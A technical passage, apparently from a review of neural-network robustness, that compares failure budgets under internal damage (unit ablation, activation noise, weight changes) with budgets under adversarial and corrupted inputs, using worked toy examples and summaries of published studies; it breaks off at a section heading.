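Averaging can make abrupt failures look gradual. Suppose accuracy stays at 90% until a critical unit is silenced, then drops to 10%. If this happens with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of units silenced in five random orders, the average curve falls in five steps of 16 points, although each run failed in a single drop. The budget also changes. For a threshold of 85%, the average curve gives a budget of 30%, while the five separate budgets average 50%. Averaging over images has a similar effect, because each prediction is either right or wrong and only the total can change smoothly.

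A mean accuracy of 50% can come from runs that are mostly near 50%, or from runs split evenly between 90% and 10%. A histogram of the individual runs shows which. Pan and colleagues calculated the kurtosis of the accuracy distribution, which is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and 1 when half the runs have one accuracy and half have another. In their networks it approached 3 under heavy damage, so those runs did not split into two such groups.

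### Four sources of uncertainty

An error bar on a failure-budget curve can describe several kinds of variation, and a caption should state which ones it includes.

- **Training seeds** change the starting weights and the order of the training images. They matter for claims about a training method, but not for a choice between two particular trained networks.
- **Ablation orders** change which units are silent at each level of damage.
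- **Noise draws** change the random values in each run. If a chip's errors are fixed at manufacture, each draw represents a different chip, and a buyer will care about the spread as well as the mean.
- **Test images** are a sample from all the images that the network might meet.

Training seeds can affect robustness much more than ordinary accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness over ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst. An earlier study of ImageNet accuracy found a standard deviation of 0.1% over 50 seeds. Many of the differences in certified robustness persisted on a second set of test data, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.46 in two comparisons, so they were not due only to the choice of test images.

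*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reported an uncertainty of ±3.4 points from testing a language model on 1,000 questions and found that variation between training runs was about twice as large. An error bar based only on the test questions would therefore omit the larger source of variation.

If an experimenter trains $S$ networks, tests $R$ orders on each, and uses the same $n$ images throughout, the variance of the mean accuracy at one damage level is roughly

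$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{order}}^2}{SR}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between seeds and 6 points between orders. Ignoring the uncertainty from the images, 100 orders on one network give a standard error of 4.0 points, while ten orders on each of ten networks give 1.4 points from the same number of runs. More seeds or orders don't reduce the uncertainty from the images.

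Testing both classifiers on the same images reduces the uncertainty in their difference, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect it. If only classifier A is right on 60 of 1,000 images and only classifier B on 40, A leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1.0. With separate sets of 1,000 images and accuracies near 75%, the standard error would be about 1.9. Using the same ablation order for two separately trained networks doesn't reduce the uncertainty in this way, because unit 17 in one has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other.

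None of these error bars covers the error from a weak attack or a poor ranking of units, which more test images can't reduce.

An error in accuracy causes a larger error in the budget where the curve is flatter. At the 80% threshold, a one-point error in accuracy shifts A's budget by about 1.1 percentage points and B's by about 3.3. To get an error range for the difference between the two budgets, the experimenter can repeatedly resample the trained networks, orders and images, and calculate both budgets each time.

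## Can input and internal budgets be put on one scale?

An internal budget of 40% of units and an input budget of 8/255 per pixel value have no common measure. Converting the input budget to a percentage, about 3%, doesn't help, because it is a percentage of the pixel range, not of the units.

If the ablation budget comes from random sets of units and the input budget from an optimised attack, any gap between them could be due to where the damage was done or how much effort went into choosing it.

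### Place and search effort

Separating the two requires four measurements:

| | Random damage | Worst-case damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inside the network** | Units silenced in random order, or noise on activations | Units chosen to do most harm, or activation changes computed from gradients |
| **At the input** | Random noise on the pixels | Adversarial examples |

Cells in the same row differ only in search effort, and cells in the same column differ only in place. Random ablation and adversarial examples are at opposite corners, so they differ in both.

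*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) contains a comparison along the bottom row. It tracked adversarial changes and random changes of the same initial size from the input through a network with skip connections. The adversarial changes grew faster from layer to layer. In the third stage of the network, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. The two kinds of change differed only in direction at the input, so direction caused the difference in growth.

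### One layer with 400 units

An invented example lets us fill in all four cells. A hidden layer has 400 units, and for one image every activation is 1. The margin is a weighted sum of these activations, with a weight of +0.1 for 300 units and −0.1 for the other 100, so it equals 30 − 10 = 20.

Setting a random 90% of the units to zero leaves 40 active and an expected margin of 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.52. Only about 3 in 10,000 random draws bring the margin to zero or below. However, deliberately choosing 200 units with positive weights, half the layer, and setting them to zero removes the margin completely.

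Silencing can only set activations to zero, so an attacker who may set them to any value can remove the margin with a smaller Euclidean change. The weight vector has length 0.1 × √400 = 2, so the smallest such change has length 20/2 = 10. It lowers the 300 helpful activations from 1 to 0.5 and raises the other 100 from 1 to 1.5. The original activation vector has length 20, so the change is half as long.

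Random noise has to be much longer to cause an error. Noise of strength $\sigma$ on each unit changes the margin by an amount with standard deviation $2\sigma$. This equals the margin of 20 when $\sigma$ is 10, which makes the noise vector about 200 long. Even then, the noise causes an error only 16% of the time.

Suppose the input has norm 50, and its worst direction moves the hidden layer 4 units towards the boundary for each unit of input. A change of length 2.5 in that direction, or 5% of the input's norm, then covers the distance of 10. If the input has 3,072 values and the network is close to linear, the square-root law for random noise implies that pixel noise must have a length of about 139 to affect the margin as much as the hidden noise does.

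As shares of the norm of the vector they are added to, the four changes are:

| | Random noise | Worst-case change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layer | 1,000% | 50% |
| Input | 277% | 5% |

The 200-fold gap between the budgets for random hidden noise and an input attack overstates how much tougher the inside of the network is than its input, because it also includes the effect of searching for the worst perturbation. If worst-case hidden noise is used as the intermediate step, the search accounts for a factor of 20 (1,000% against 50%) and the place for a factor of 10 (50% against 5%). If random input noise is used instead, the search accounts for a factor of 55 and the place for 3.6. The effect of place therefore has to be reported separately for random and worst-case damage.

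Different kinds of random damage inside the network also affect the margin differently. Silencing 360 units moves the activation vector a distance of about 19 and lowers the margin by 18 on average. Gaussian noise of the same length typically changes the margin by only 1.9. Noise pushes activations both up and down, so its effects mostly cancel, but silencing shrinks the whole vector towards zero, where the margin is also zero.

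### One change for all images or one for each

Ablation also differs from most attacks, which compute a new change for every image. An ablation experiment silences one set of units and runs the whole test set through the damaged network.

We can add to the example a second image from the other class, with the 300 positively weighted units at 0 and the other 100 at 2. Its margin in favour of its own class is also 20, and its smallest harmful change also has length 10. An attacker who can change each image's activations separately can make the classifier get both wrong with changes of length 10. A single change added to both activation vectors cannot do this at any length, because it raises one margin by as much as it lowers the other. On a test set with equal numbers of these two images, separate attacks reduce accuracy to 0%, but a shared change cannot reduce it below 50%.

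The same difference appears when units are silenced. Breaking the first image takes 200 units and breaking the second takes 100. A set that breaks both has to contain all 400 units, because once the 100 with negative weights are silent, every remaining unit supports the first image's class.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) added a computed vector to the activations at the start of a text to make a language model continue it with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens (words or word fragments). When one vector had to work for $n$ different texts, each with its own target sequence, the longest sequence it could force was about $1/n$ as long as for a single text. He tested up to eight texts.

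A worst-case ablation curve should therefore be compared with an attack that computes one change for the whole test set. Alternatively, one can choose the silenced units separately for each image and compare the result with an ordinary per-image attack. The distinction matters less for random damage, because drawing a new set of units for each image gives the same expected accuracy as using one random set for all images, although single runs with a shared set vary more.

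### What a common scale has to assume

Matching the search effort still leaves the problem of units. These are the main candidates for a common scale, with the values they give to the two worst-case changes in the example:

| Scale | Hidden layer | Input | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative norm | 50% | 5% | How large is the change compared with the vector it alters? |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 6 dB | 26 dB | The same, in logarithms |
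| Hidden displacement | 10 | 10 or more | How far does the change move a chosen layer? |
| Lost margin | 20 | 20 | How much of the correct class's lead does it remove? |
| Bits controlled | up to 6,400 | up to 24,576 | How many settings can the attacker choose from? |

The figures in bits are based on 16-bit activations and 8-bit pixel values. The hidden layer's budget is four times the input's when measured by the length of the change (10 against 2.5) and ten times when measured by relative norm. The two budgets are equal when measured by lost margin.

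Each of these scales requires a choice about which changes count as equal in size, and that choice largely determines how the input and internal budgets compare.

### Relative norm

Both distances in the example come from one formula. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a thesis, distinguishes the output margin, which is a difference between scores, from hidden and input margins, which are distances to the decision boundary. At any layer, the distance is approximately

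$$d_l\approx\frac{\text{output margin}}{\|\nabla_{l}\,(\text{output margin})\|}$$

where $\nabla_l$ is the gradient with respect to that layer's activations. This gives 20/2 = 10 at the hidden layer and 20/8 = 2.5 at the input. The formula is exact for linear networks, but the thesis warns that it can be poor for others.

Plain distances are a bad basis for comparing input and internal budgets because a network can change the scale of its activations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that networks with unbounded hidden units made their activations very large when their training included perturbed activations. Dividing each distance by the norm of the vector it applies to removes the effect of scale.

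If $G$ is the gain from the input towards the boundary, $x$ the input and $h$ the hidden vector, the relative hidden budget divided by the relative input budget is

$$\frac{d_h/\|h\|}{d_x/\|x\|}=\frac{G\,\|x\|}{\|h\|}=\frac{4\times 50}{20}=10$$

The margin cancels, so the ratio depends only on how much more the layers between the input and the hidden layer stretch the worst direction than they stretch the image itself. With a gain of 0.4, the two relative budgets would be equal. Measuring how noise shrank on its way through VGG-19 was a similar test, but for average directions.

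Relative norm also has a loophole. Suppose the 400 units are active for every image. We can add 9 to each activation by changing the units' biases, and subtract 180 from the margin by changing the readout's bias. Every prediction stays the same, and so does the input budget. The activation vector now has length 200, though, so the smallest harmful change falls from 50% of the norm to 5%. The ablation budget also falls, because silencing units at zero now removes ten times as much per unit, and the expected margin reaches zero when only 10% of the units are silent.

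The thesis describes a normalisation that avoids this problem. It divides the distance by the square root of the activations' total variance over many images, and adding a constant to the activations doesn't change their variance. The thesis presents this as only a partial solution. One weakness is that a few units that vary widely can dominate the total even if the readout doesn't use them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that a plain norm is reasonable for pixels, whose values have comparable distributions, but that the distribution may differ between hidden neurons. Its experiments therefore include a normalised distance for hidden layers.

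Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, built relative scaling into a single measure for the whole network. Their all-layer margin allows a change $\delta_i$ after every layer $f_i$ at once:

$$h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|,\qquad m=\min\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$$

Here $h_0$ is the input, and the minimum covers all combinations of changes that cause an error. The measure divides each change by the norm of the previous layer's output, not of the vector that receives the change, so a hidden change of length 10 in the example counts as 10/50, or 20%, instead of 50%. Wei and Ma designed the measure to bound generalisation error. It suits that purpose because it covers all layers together, but for the same reason it can't show whether the network is more vulnerable to changes in its input or in its hidden layers.

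A signal-to-noise ratio, which Galloway and colleagues used for their horizontal axis, is relative norm on a logarithmic scale, so it has the same loopholes.

### Hidden displacement

An experimenter can also express input damage in the units of internal damage by running the original and the altered image through the network and measuring how much a chosen layer's activations change.

The gain links the two budgets. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified defences, explains that a transformation's worst-case gain, its Lipschitz constant, limits how much an input change can affect the output. The gain of 4 in the example applies only to movement towards the boundary for one image. If the largest gain in any direction is 6, no input change shorter than 10/6, or about 1.7, can move the hidden layer far enough to cause an error.

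On this scale, the worst-case internal budget cannot exceed the input budget, provided that all the image information the network uses passes through the chosen layer. This is because an attacker who controls the layer directly can reproduce any displacement that an input change produces. An input change may also move the layer's activations in directions that don't bring them closer to the boundary. If it moves them 10 units towards the boundary and 15 units sideways, the total displacement is about 18 units.

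Training can therefore raise the input budget without changing the internal one. If training cuts the gain from 4 to 1, the smallest harmful input change grows from 2.5 to 10, while the hidden distance stays at 10. This could explain why *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) found that networks trained to resist input attacks were still highly susceptible to small changes in their hidden layers.

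How severe an attack looks depends heavily on the layer where displacement is measured. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared clean inputs with attacked and harmlessly transformed versions in 12 combinations of dataset and model. Attacks caused unusual growth in the displacement much more often than harmless changes did, and the largest single jump between layers often accounted for most of that growth. An attack would therefore look much milder if displacement were measured just before such a jump than just after it.

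Comparisons between networks are even harder. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) notes that a limit on pixel changes does not limit feature changes. Adding one block to a network also tends to change the size of all its features. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) calls comparisons of hidden distortion meaningless if they depend on the scale of the features.

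Even within one network, the effect of a displacement depends on its direction as well as its size. In the 400-unit layer, a displacement of 10 can remove the margin, double it or leave it unchanged. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of direction in a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. For rewordings that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, they shifted the output of one attention component along the difference between the original and the reworded question. This repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random shifts of the same size repaired none in 148 attempts, and shifts along directions taken from other questions with the same answer letter repaired 10 in 148.

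Hu and colleagues also found a substantial gap between the effects of changing one internal state and of the full rewording. They changed the state at only one position in the text, but a rewording also changes the states at other positions, which later layers use. The condition that everything passes through the chosen layer is therefore not met here.

### Lost margin

Measuring damage by the margin it removes takes direction into account. Silencing a random 90% of the units reduces the margin of 20 by 18 on average, and an input attack of length 1.25 reduces it by 10. This measure is good for comparing the harm done by two specific kinds of damage.

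Lost margin can't be used to compare budgets, however. A prediction fails when it has lost its whole margin, so an image that starts with a margin of 20 has a budget of 20 for every kind of damage. To measure robustness, we have to convert the lost margin back into a distance, which brings back the problem of units. For this reason, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) defines the margin separately from the distance that a layer's representation must move to produce a given change in the scores.

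Gradient-based estimates of the lost margin can also be badly wrong. Hu and colleagues paired 500 questions with six published types of rewording. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, answered 399 of the original questions correctly but failed on 193 of the 2,394 rewordings of those questions. For each rewording, they predicted the lost margin by multiplying the displacement halfway through the network by the gradient of the margin, then divided the result by the margin available. A ratio above 1 should mean failure, but almost none exceeded 1.

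The ratio was a poor guide even to relative risk. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, was 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. The original margin alone, which contains no information about the rewording, reached 0.869. Adding the size of the displacement halfway through the network and its growth by the final layers raised this to 0.907. Hu and colleagues reject only this estimate, made at one layer and one position, not gradient estimates in general.

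### Bits controlled

Fort's scale ignores distance and counts choices. His attack resistance is the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one bit of the output. If each activation vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, and control over one token's activations is enough to force $\kappa$ output tokens, the resistance is

$$\chi=\frac{d\,p}{\kappa\,\log_2 V}$$

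He obtained $\kappa$ from the sequence length at which half the attacks succeeded, much as a midpoint noise level comes from a noise curve. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, each activation vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits in all, and one output token is worth about 15.6 bits. Fort compared attacks on its activations with attacks that replace the input tokens themselves:

| Attack on | Output tokens forced per token attacked | Input bits per output bit |
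| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Input tokens | 0.12 | 8.3 |

The activation attack is about 200 times as strong as the input attack per token attacked, but 2.6 times weaker per bit. Fort considers the per-bit difference small for two such different attacks, and takes it as support for the idea that networks are vulnerable because attackers control many more dimensions than the output has. Resistance varied more between the eight models he tested, from 15 to 49, than between the two attacks.

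The count of 16 bits per activation is doubtful, and Fort himself thinks the model probably doesn't use them all. If it used only about six, the two resistances would be equal. Gradient descent found the activation changes, while a greedy search chose the tokens one at a time, so a better search for either could also change the ratio.

The larger problem for failure budgets is that Fort set no limit on the size of the changes. A slight change to an activation uses as many bits as an enormous one. In the 400-unit example, the attacker controls thousands of bits and needs to determine only one, the choice between two classes. That surplus may help explain why attacks succeed, but it doesn't measure how large a change the classifier can withstand.

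### Damage to inputs and weights at once

Instead of converting one budget into another, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, allowed both kinds of damage together and calculated how much margin they could remove. Let every input value change by up to $\varepsilon_x$ and every weight in one layer by up to $\varepsilon_w$. For a network with one hidden layer, whose weights $W$ are the ones that change, their bound becomes

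$$\text{lost margin}\le\|w\|_1\big(\varepsilon_w\|x\|_1+\varepsilon_x\|W\|_\infty+d\,\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_w\big)$$

Here $w$ contains the readout weights for the margin, $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any hidden unit, and $d$ is the number of input values. The first term accounts for the weight changes, the second accounts for the input changes, and the third arises because altered weights also multiply the altered part of the input.

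In the 400-unit example, $\|w\|_1$ is 40. Suppose $\|x\|_1$ is 2,500 and $\|W\|_\infty$ is 25. The bound then guarantees the prediction against input changes below 0.02 if the weights are intact, and against weight changes below 0.0002 if the input is intact. An input change of 0.01 and a weight change of 0.0001 together use up the entire margin. Both kinds of damage reduce the same margin, so the two separate guarantees don't combine into a joint one.

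The bound can also be used to convert between weight and input changes, since a weight change of 0.0001 reduces the guaranteed margin as much as an input change of 0.01. The conversion rate differs between images because weight changes reduce the guaranteed margin more when $\|x\|_1$ is larger. The rate compares reductions in the guaranteed margin, not the actual margin. The bound is loose in deeper networks for the same reason as the bound for crashed neurons.

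The bound can be exact when only the last layer's weights change. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) shows that changing each of these weights by up to $\varepsilon$ reduces the margin between two classes by at most $2\varepsilon\|h\|_1$, where $h$ is the vector of activations entering the layer. The factor of 2 is there because the weights of both classes can change. With 400 activations of 1, changing every weight by 0.025 can remove exactly 20.

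Tsai and colleagues trained small four-layer digit classifiers and attacked their inputs and weights simultaneously for 100 steps. They plotted accuracy as a contour map, with the input limit on one axis and the weight limit on the other. The network trained only against input attacks was less robust to weight changes than the one trained normally. Adding a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes raised the area score for the whole map by about 24% in the best case.

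That score again depends on an exchange rate, because the range chosen for each axis determines how much each kind of damage counts. The map itself doesn't depend on one. If one network is more accurate than another at every combination of input and weight limits, it is more robust under any exchange rate, at least against the attacks used to draw the map.

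## Do classifiers that withstand internal damage also withstand perturbed inputs?

In Tsai and colleagues' small digit classifiers, training against input attacks reduced robustness to weight changes.

A general answer needs many more networks. An experimenter could draw an ablation curve and a robustness curve for each one, then check whether the networks with large ablation budgets also have large input budgets. It is unclear how many studies have done this, and none of the five interventions described below includes such a test. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it bears differently on three claims:

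- Across networks, the two budgets correlate.
- Raising one budget raises the other.
- Engineers can measure the ablation budget instead of attacking the input.

The budgets could correlate without either affecting the other, for example because large margins raise both. Even a causal link might be too weak or too narrow to make attacks unnecessary.

### A different internal budget for each layer

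Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that convolutional networks are considered robust because of tests with altered images. They damaged the networks' weights and architecture instead. When they randomly removed over 70% of the connections in AlexNet's top convolutional or fully connected layers, performance fell by less than 30%. The same damage to the first convolutional layer reduced performance almost to chance.

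The first layer of the original AlexNet has about 35,000 of the network's roughly 60 million weights, so 70% of that layer is about 0.04% of the whole network. An experimenter could therefore compare a network's input budget with many different internal budgets. Anyone looking for a correlation should choose the layers in advance, because trying every layer and reporting the best match would make a chance correlation look real.

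### Class selectivity has opposite effects on corruptions and attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed how strongly units favour a single class. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{cross-entropy}-\alpha\,\overline{S}$$

Here $\overline{S}$ is the class selectivity averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. Training discourages selective units when $\alpha$ is negative and encourages them when $\alpha$ is positive. The term excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

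For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 ResNet18 networks on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and tested them on 15 natural corruptions at five severities. Average accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 13.5% without the extra term to 17% with $\alpha=-2$. Lower selectivity helped against all 15 corruptions in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in the larger ResNet50, and 14 of 19 in a CIFAR-10 network. The benefit remained after they divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy don't explain it.

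The result was the opposite for adversarial attacks. Leavitt and Morcos used FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and PGD, which takes many small ones. Networks with higher selectivity kept more of their accuracy as the perturbations grew. One sentence in section 4.2 of the paper states the opposite, but the figure it refers to and the paper's conclusion both support this result.

Unless the PGD attack ran for hundreds of steps, it tested only very small changes to the input. It allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255, but each step moved a value by only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, reaching the limit takes about 630 steps. In 40 steps, the number Leavitt and Morcos used for a related analysis, a value can move by at most 0.004, or about 1/255.

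To check for gradient masking, they made adversarial examples on networks trained without the extra term and tested them on the networks trained with it. The high-selectivity networks again did better when the perturbations were strong, so masking can't be the whole explanation. They did not try gradient-free attacks, so the size of the true effect is uncertain.

Leavitt and Morcos also offer a mechanism. In high-selectivity networks, a small change to the input affected the output less. In low-selectivity networks, perturbed images changed the early layers' activations along more dimensions, and units responded to input changes more consistently from image to image. They argue that this gives an attacker more ways to change the network's output.

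Training for robustness also changes selectivity. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted images, lowered selectivity about as much as setting $\alpha$ between −0.1 and −0.2 did. When Leavitt and Morcos excluded units that had stopped responding, training on PGD attacks raised selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it further.

They drew no ablation curves, so their results bear only indirectly on ablation budgets. But if resistance to corruptions and resistance to attacks move in opposite directions across a set of networks, no ablation budget can rise steadily with both. In the experiments by Morcos and colleagues, batch normalisation made units less selective and networks more tolerant of ablation. If low selectivity was the reason for that tolerance, a large ablation budget would go with resistance to corruptions and vulnerability to attacks. This is weak evidence, because batch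 normalisation changes much else in a network.

### Removing the most sensitive features

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, started from the inside. They asked how far a single neuron's output can move before the prediction changes. For the features that feed directly into the class scores, the answer has a simple formula. If $s_y$ is the score of the correct class, $s_r$ the score of a rival, and $W_{iy}$ and $W_{ir}$ the weights from feature $i$ to those two scores, the two classes tie when the feature changes by

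$$\Delta_i=\frac{s_y-s_r}{W_{ir}-W_{iy}}$$

In the cat image, where "cat" leads "dog" by a margin of 1.5, a feature with a weight of −0.1 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog" would have to rise by 1.5/0.3 = 5 to eliminate the margin. This required change, $\Delta_i$, is a failure budget for one feature and one image, and a feature is sensitive if its $\Delta_i$ is small.

Suri and Evans tried to make a classifier more robust by removing its most sensitive features, but removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. No amount of pruning improved robustness without destroying accuracy. Removing nearly 50% of the features, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to either.

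The formula suggests why, since a large difference between a feature's weights for two classes both makes the feature sensitive and allows it to tell the classes apart. The features that an attacker can exploit most easily are therefore often the ones that produce the margin.

Suri and Evans report their pruning results as a few numbers in the text, without curves, and don't name the attack they used or test for gradient masking. Their main PGD attack already succeeded on at least 97.8% of images for the networks with ordinary training, so the robustness of those networks to that attack couldn't have fallen by three points. The reported three-point fall must come from a network trained to resist attacks or from a weaker attack.

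Another of their experiments connects the two spaces more directly. They searched for a small change to the image that would produce the output expected when one sensitive feature moved by its $\Delta_i$. They tried up to 16 features per image and compared the results with PGD. These are success rates on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | One feature | 16 features |
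| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 99.9% |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 78.3% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 47.9% |
| With a penalty on sensitive features | 92.9% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 66.9% |

For the first two networks, the 16-feature attack did almost as well as PGD, so an attacker can perturb the image to exploit weaknesses that were found with an internal measurement.

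Making features less sensitive in the third network seems to have caused almost no loss of accuracy. It may also have made the network more robust to attacks than the ordinary one, but by less than the PGD result suggests. The 16-feature attack succeeded much more often than PGD under the same limit, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 17% of the images. Suri and Evans also report that adversarial examples made on an ordinary network often fooled the third network. Both results are warning signs of gradient masking.

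### Keeping the most stable units

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, removed units according to how much they react to corruptions such as fog and blur. For each unit $P$ in the first stage of a ResNet-18, they averaged the ratio

$$\frac{\|P(x)-P(h(x))\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}$$

over many images, where $h(x)$ is the corrupted version of image $x$. They then kept either the more stable half of the units or the less stable half, set the others to zero, and trained a new linear output layer on clean images. The loss of accuracy from clean to corrupted images was smaller with the stable half, and this advantage was consistent across 15 kinds of corruption.

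The experiment involved no attack, so gradient masking can't have affected it, but it also gives no information about adversarial robustness. A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on corrupted images. A network that falls from 60% to 40% loses more than one that falls from 40% to 28%, but it is still more accurate on those images. Because the output layer was new, the result is closer to a probe's accuracy than to an ablation budget.

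Yang and colleagues based a training method on the finding. Early in training, they keep the most stable first-stage filters and replace the rest with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of them. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, this reduced a ResNet-50's error on a standard measure from 76.7 to 72.4, but its accuracy on uncorrupted images fell from 75.7% to 74.5%.

They also found that stable features become rarer with depth. Cheney and colleagues found the opposite order for internal damage in AlexNet, where the first layer was far more fragile than the top ones. The networks and measures differ, but the two results suggest that the layers most vulnerable to lost connections need not be the ones whose activations change most when the input is corrupted.

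### Noise in the neurons that matter least

Internal noise has a longer history as a defence. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* (2020) describes a front end for image classifiers, modelled on the primate visual system, that includes a source of randomness. Networks with this front end beat the originals by 18% on a benchmark that combines attacks and common corruptions. A combined score can hide opposite effects of the kind that Leavitt and Morcos found. The front end's other components also contributed, so the improvement isn't due to noise alone.

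Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons*, tried to add noise without losing accuracy. They took networks trained against attacks and gave each convolutional layer a cheap approximation $\tilde z$ of its activations $z$, computed from a randomly compressed version of the layer's input. For each image, the neurons with the largest approximate values count as essential and keep their exact activations. The others take the approximate ones:

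$$z'=m\odot z+(1-m)\odot\tilde z$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for essential neurons and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The approximation error serves as the noise. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel value:

| Neurons approximated | Clean images | FGSM, one step | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
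| 0% | 81.7% | 57.1% | 52.5% | 48.9% |
| 90% | 82.4% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 64.7% |
| 99% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 67.1% |

The column for clean images is a kind of internal damage curve, and it barely falls. But the damage is mild, because the approximate values keep much of the original information and the networks had some further training to adapt to them.

Several details point to gradient masking in the other columns, where the network appears more robust to attacks as internal damage increases. Twenty PGD steps should do clearly more harm than one FGSM step, as they do in the network without approximation, but with 99% of neurons approximated the difference is only 0.06 points. AutoAttack then finds errors that PGD missed on at least another 7% of images.

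Liu and colleagues took their attacks from a standard software library and did not adapt them to the defence, so they did not rule out gradient masking. In a related experiment, they put the noise in the essential neurons instead. Clean accuracy fell even with 20% of neurons affected, but accuracy under PGD rose. They think the noise there probably obscures the gradients that PGD relies on. Noise in the other neurons might have the same effect.

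### Noise shaped like the expected damage

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* is the most informative of the noise studies because it compares different shapes of noise at the same average strength. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and then followed four steps:

1. Run clean and altered versions of the training images through the network and record how the activations of the second convolutional layer differ.
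2. Compute the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each unit varies and which units vary together.
3. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer.
4. Freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images.

For comparison, they used noise that kept each unit's share of the variance but not the correlations between units, and noise that was equally strong in every unit. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives average accuracies for some of the image changes, with attacks limited to 0.16 per pixel value:

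| Change to the image | Full covariance | No correlations | Equal noise | No noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Impulse noise | 82% | 72% | 69% | 57% |
| Brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |

Equal noise did not change accuracy on blurred or rotated images, and it reduced accuracy on images with altered brightness. Learning to tolerate internal noise is therefore not enough to make a network robust to input changes in general. It helps if the noise moves the activations in the same directions as the input change.

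Noise fitted to one natural change to the input gave little protection against most others, but noise fitted to one gradient attack worked about equally well against other attacks. A noise budget measured with equal noise in every unit would not show these differences.

The results for natural changes don't depend on gradients, so gradient masking can't explain them. The results for attacks are less certain, because none of the attacks averaged its gradients over several draws of the noise and the researchers didn't explicitly test for masking. AutoPGD did more harm than Square, which uses only the network's outputs. This is what we would expect without masking, but it is weak evidence because random variation in the outputs can also interfere with Square. Ordinary adversarial training did better than the shaped noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under PGD at a limit of 0.1.

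### Large margins and shared directions

The layer of 100 cat units, with its threshold of 0.6 and ablation budget of 40%, can also show when the two budgets should agree. Suppose each unit's output measures how far an image extends along one direction in pixel space, and this output is 1 for a particular cat image.

If all 100 units measure the same direction, an attacker can lower every output by 0.4 with a single change of length 0.4. If they measure 100 directions at right angles to each other, the attacker has to move along all of them. The gradient of the average then has a length of only $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so the smallest harmful change has length 0.4/0.1 = 4. Lowering the network's threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 doubles the margin and gives two more cases:

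| Units | Threshold | Ablation budget | Input budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction | 0.6 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Different directions | 0.6 | 40% | 4 |
| Same direction | 0.2 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Different directions | 0.2 | 80% | 8 |

Doubling the margin doubles both budgets, so the budgets would correlate perfectly among networks that differ only in their margins. Making the units measure different directions increases the input budget tenfold but leaves the ablation curve unchanged.

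Copies of a unit protect against ablation, but not against an input change that moves all of them together. Adding 900 copies would let the network with the 0.6 threshold tolerate the loss of 400 units instead of 40, but an attacker would still need to change the input by only 0.4.

### Do the budgets correlate?

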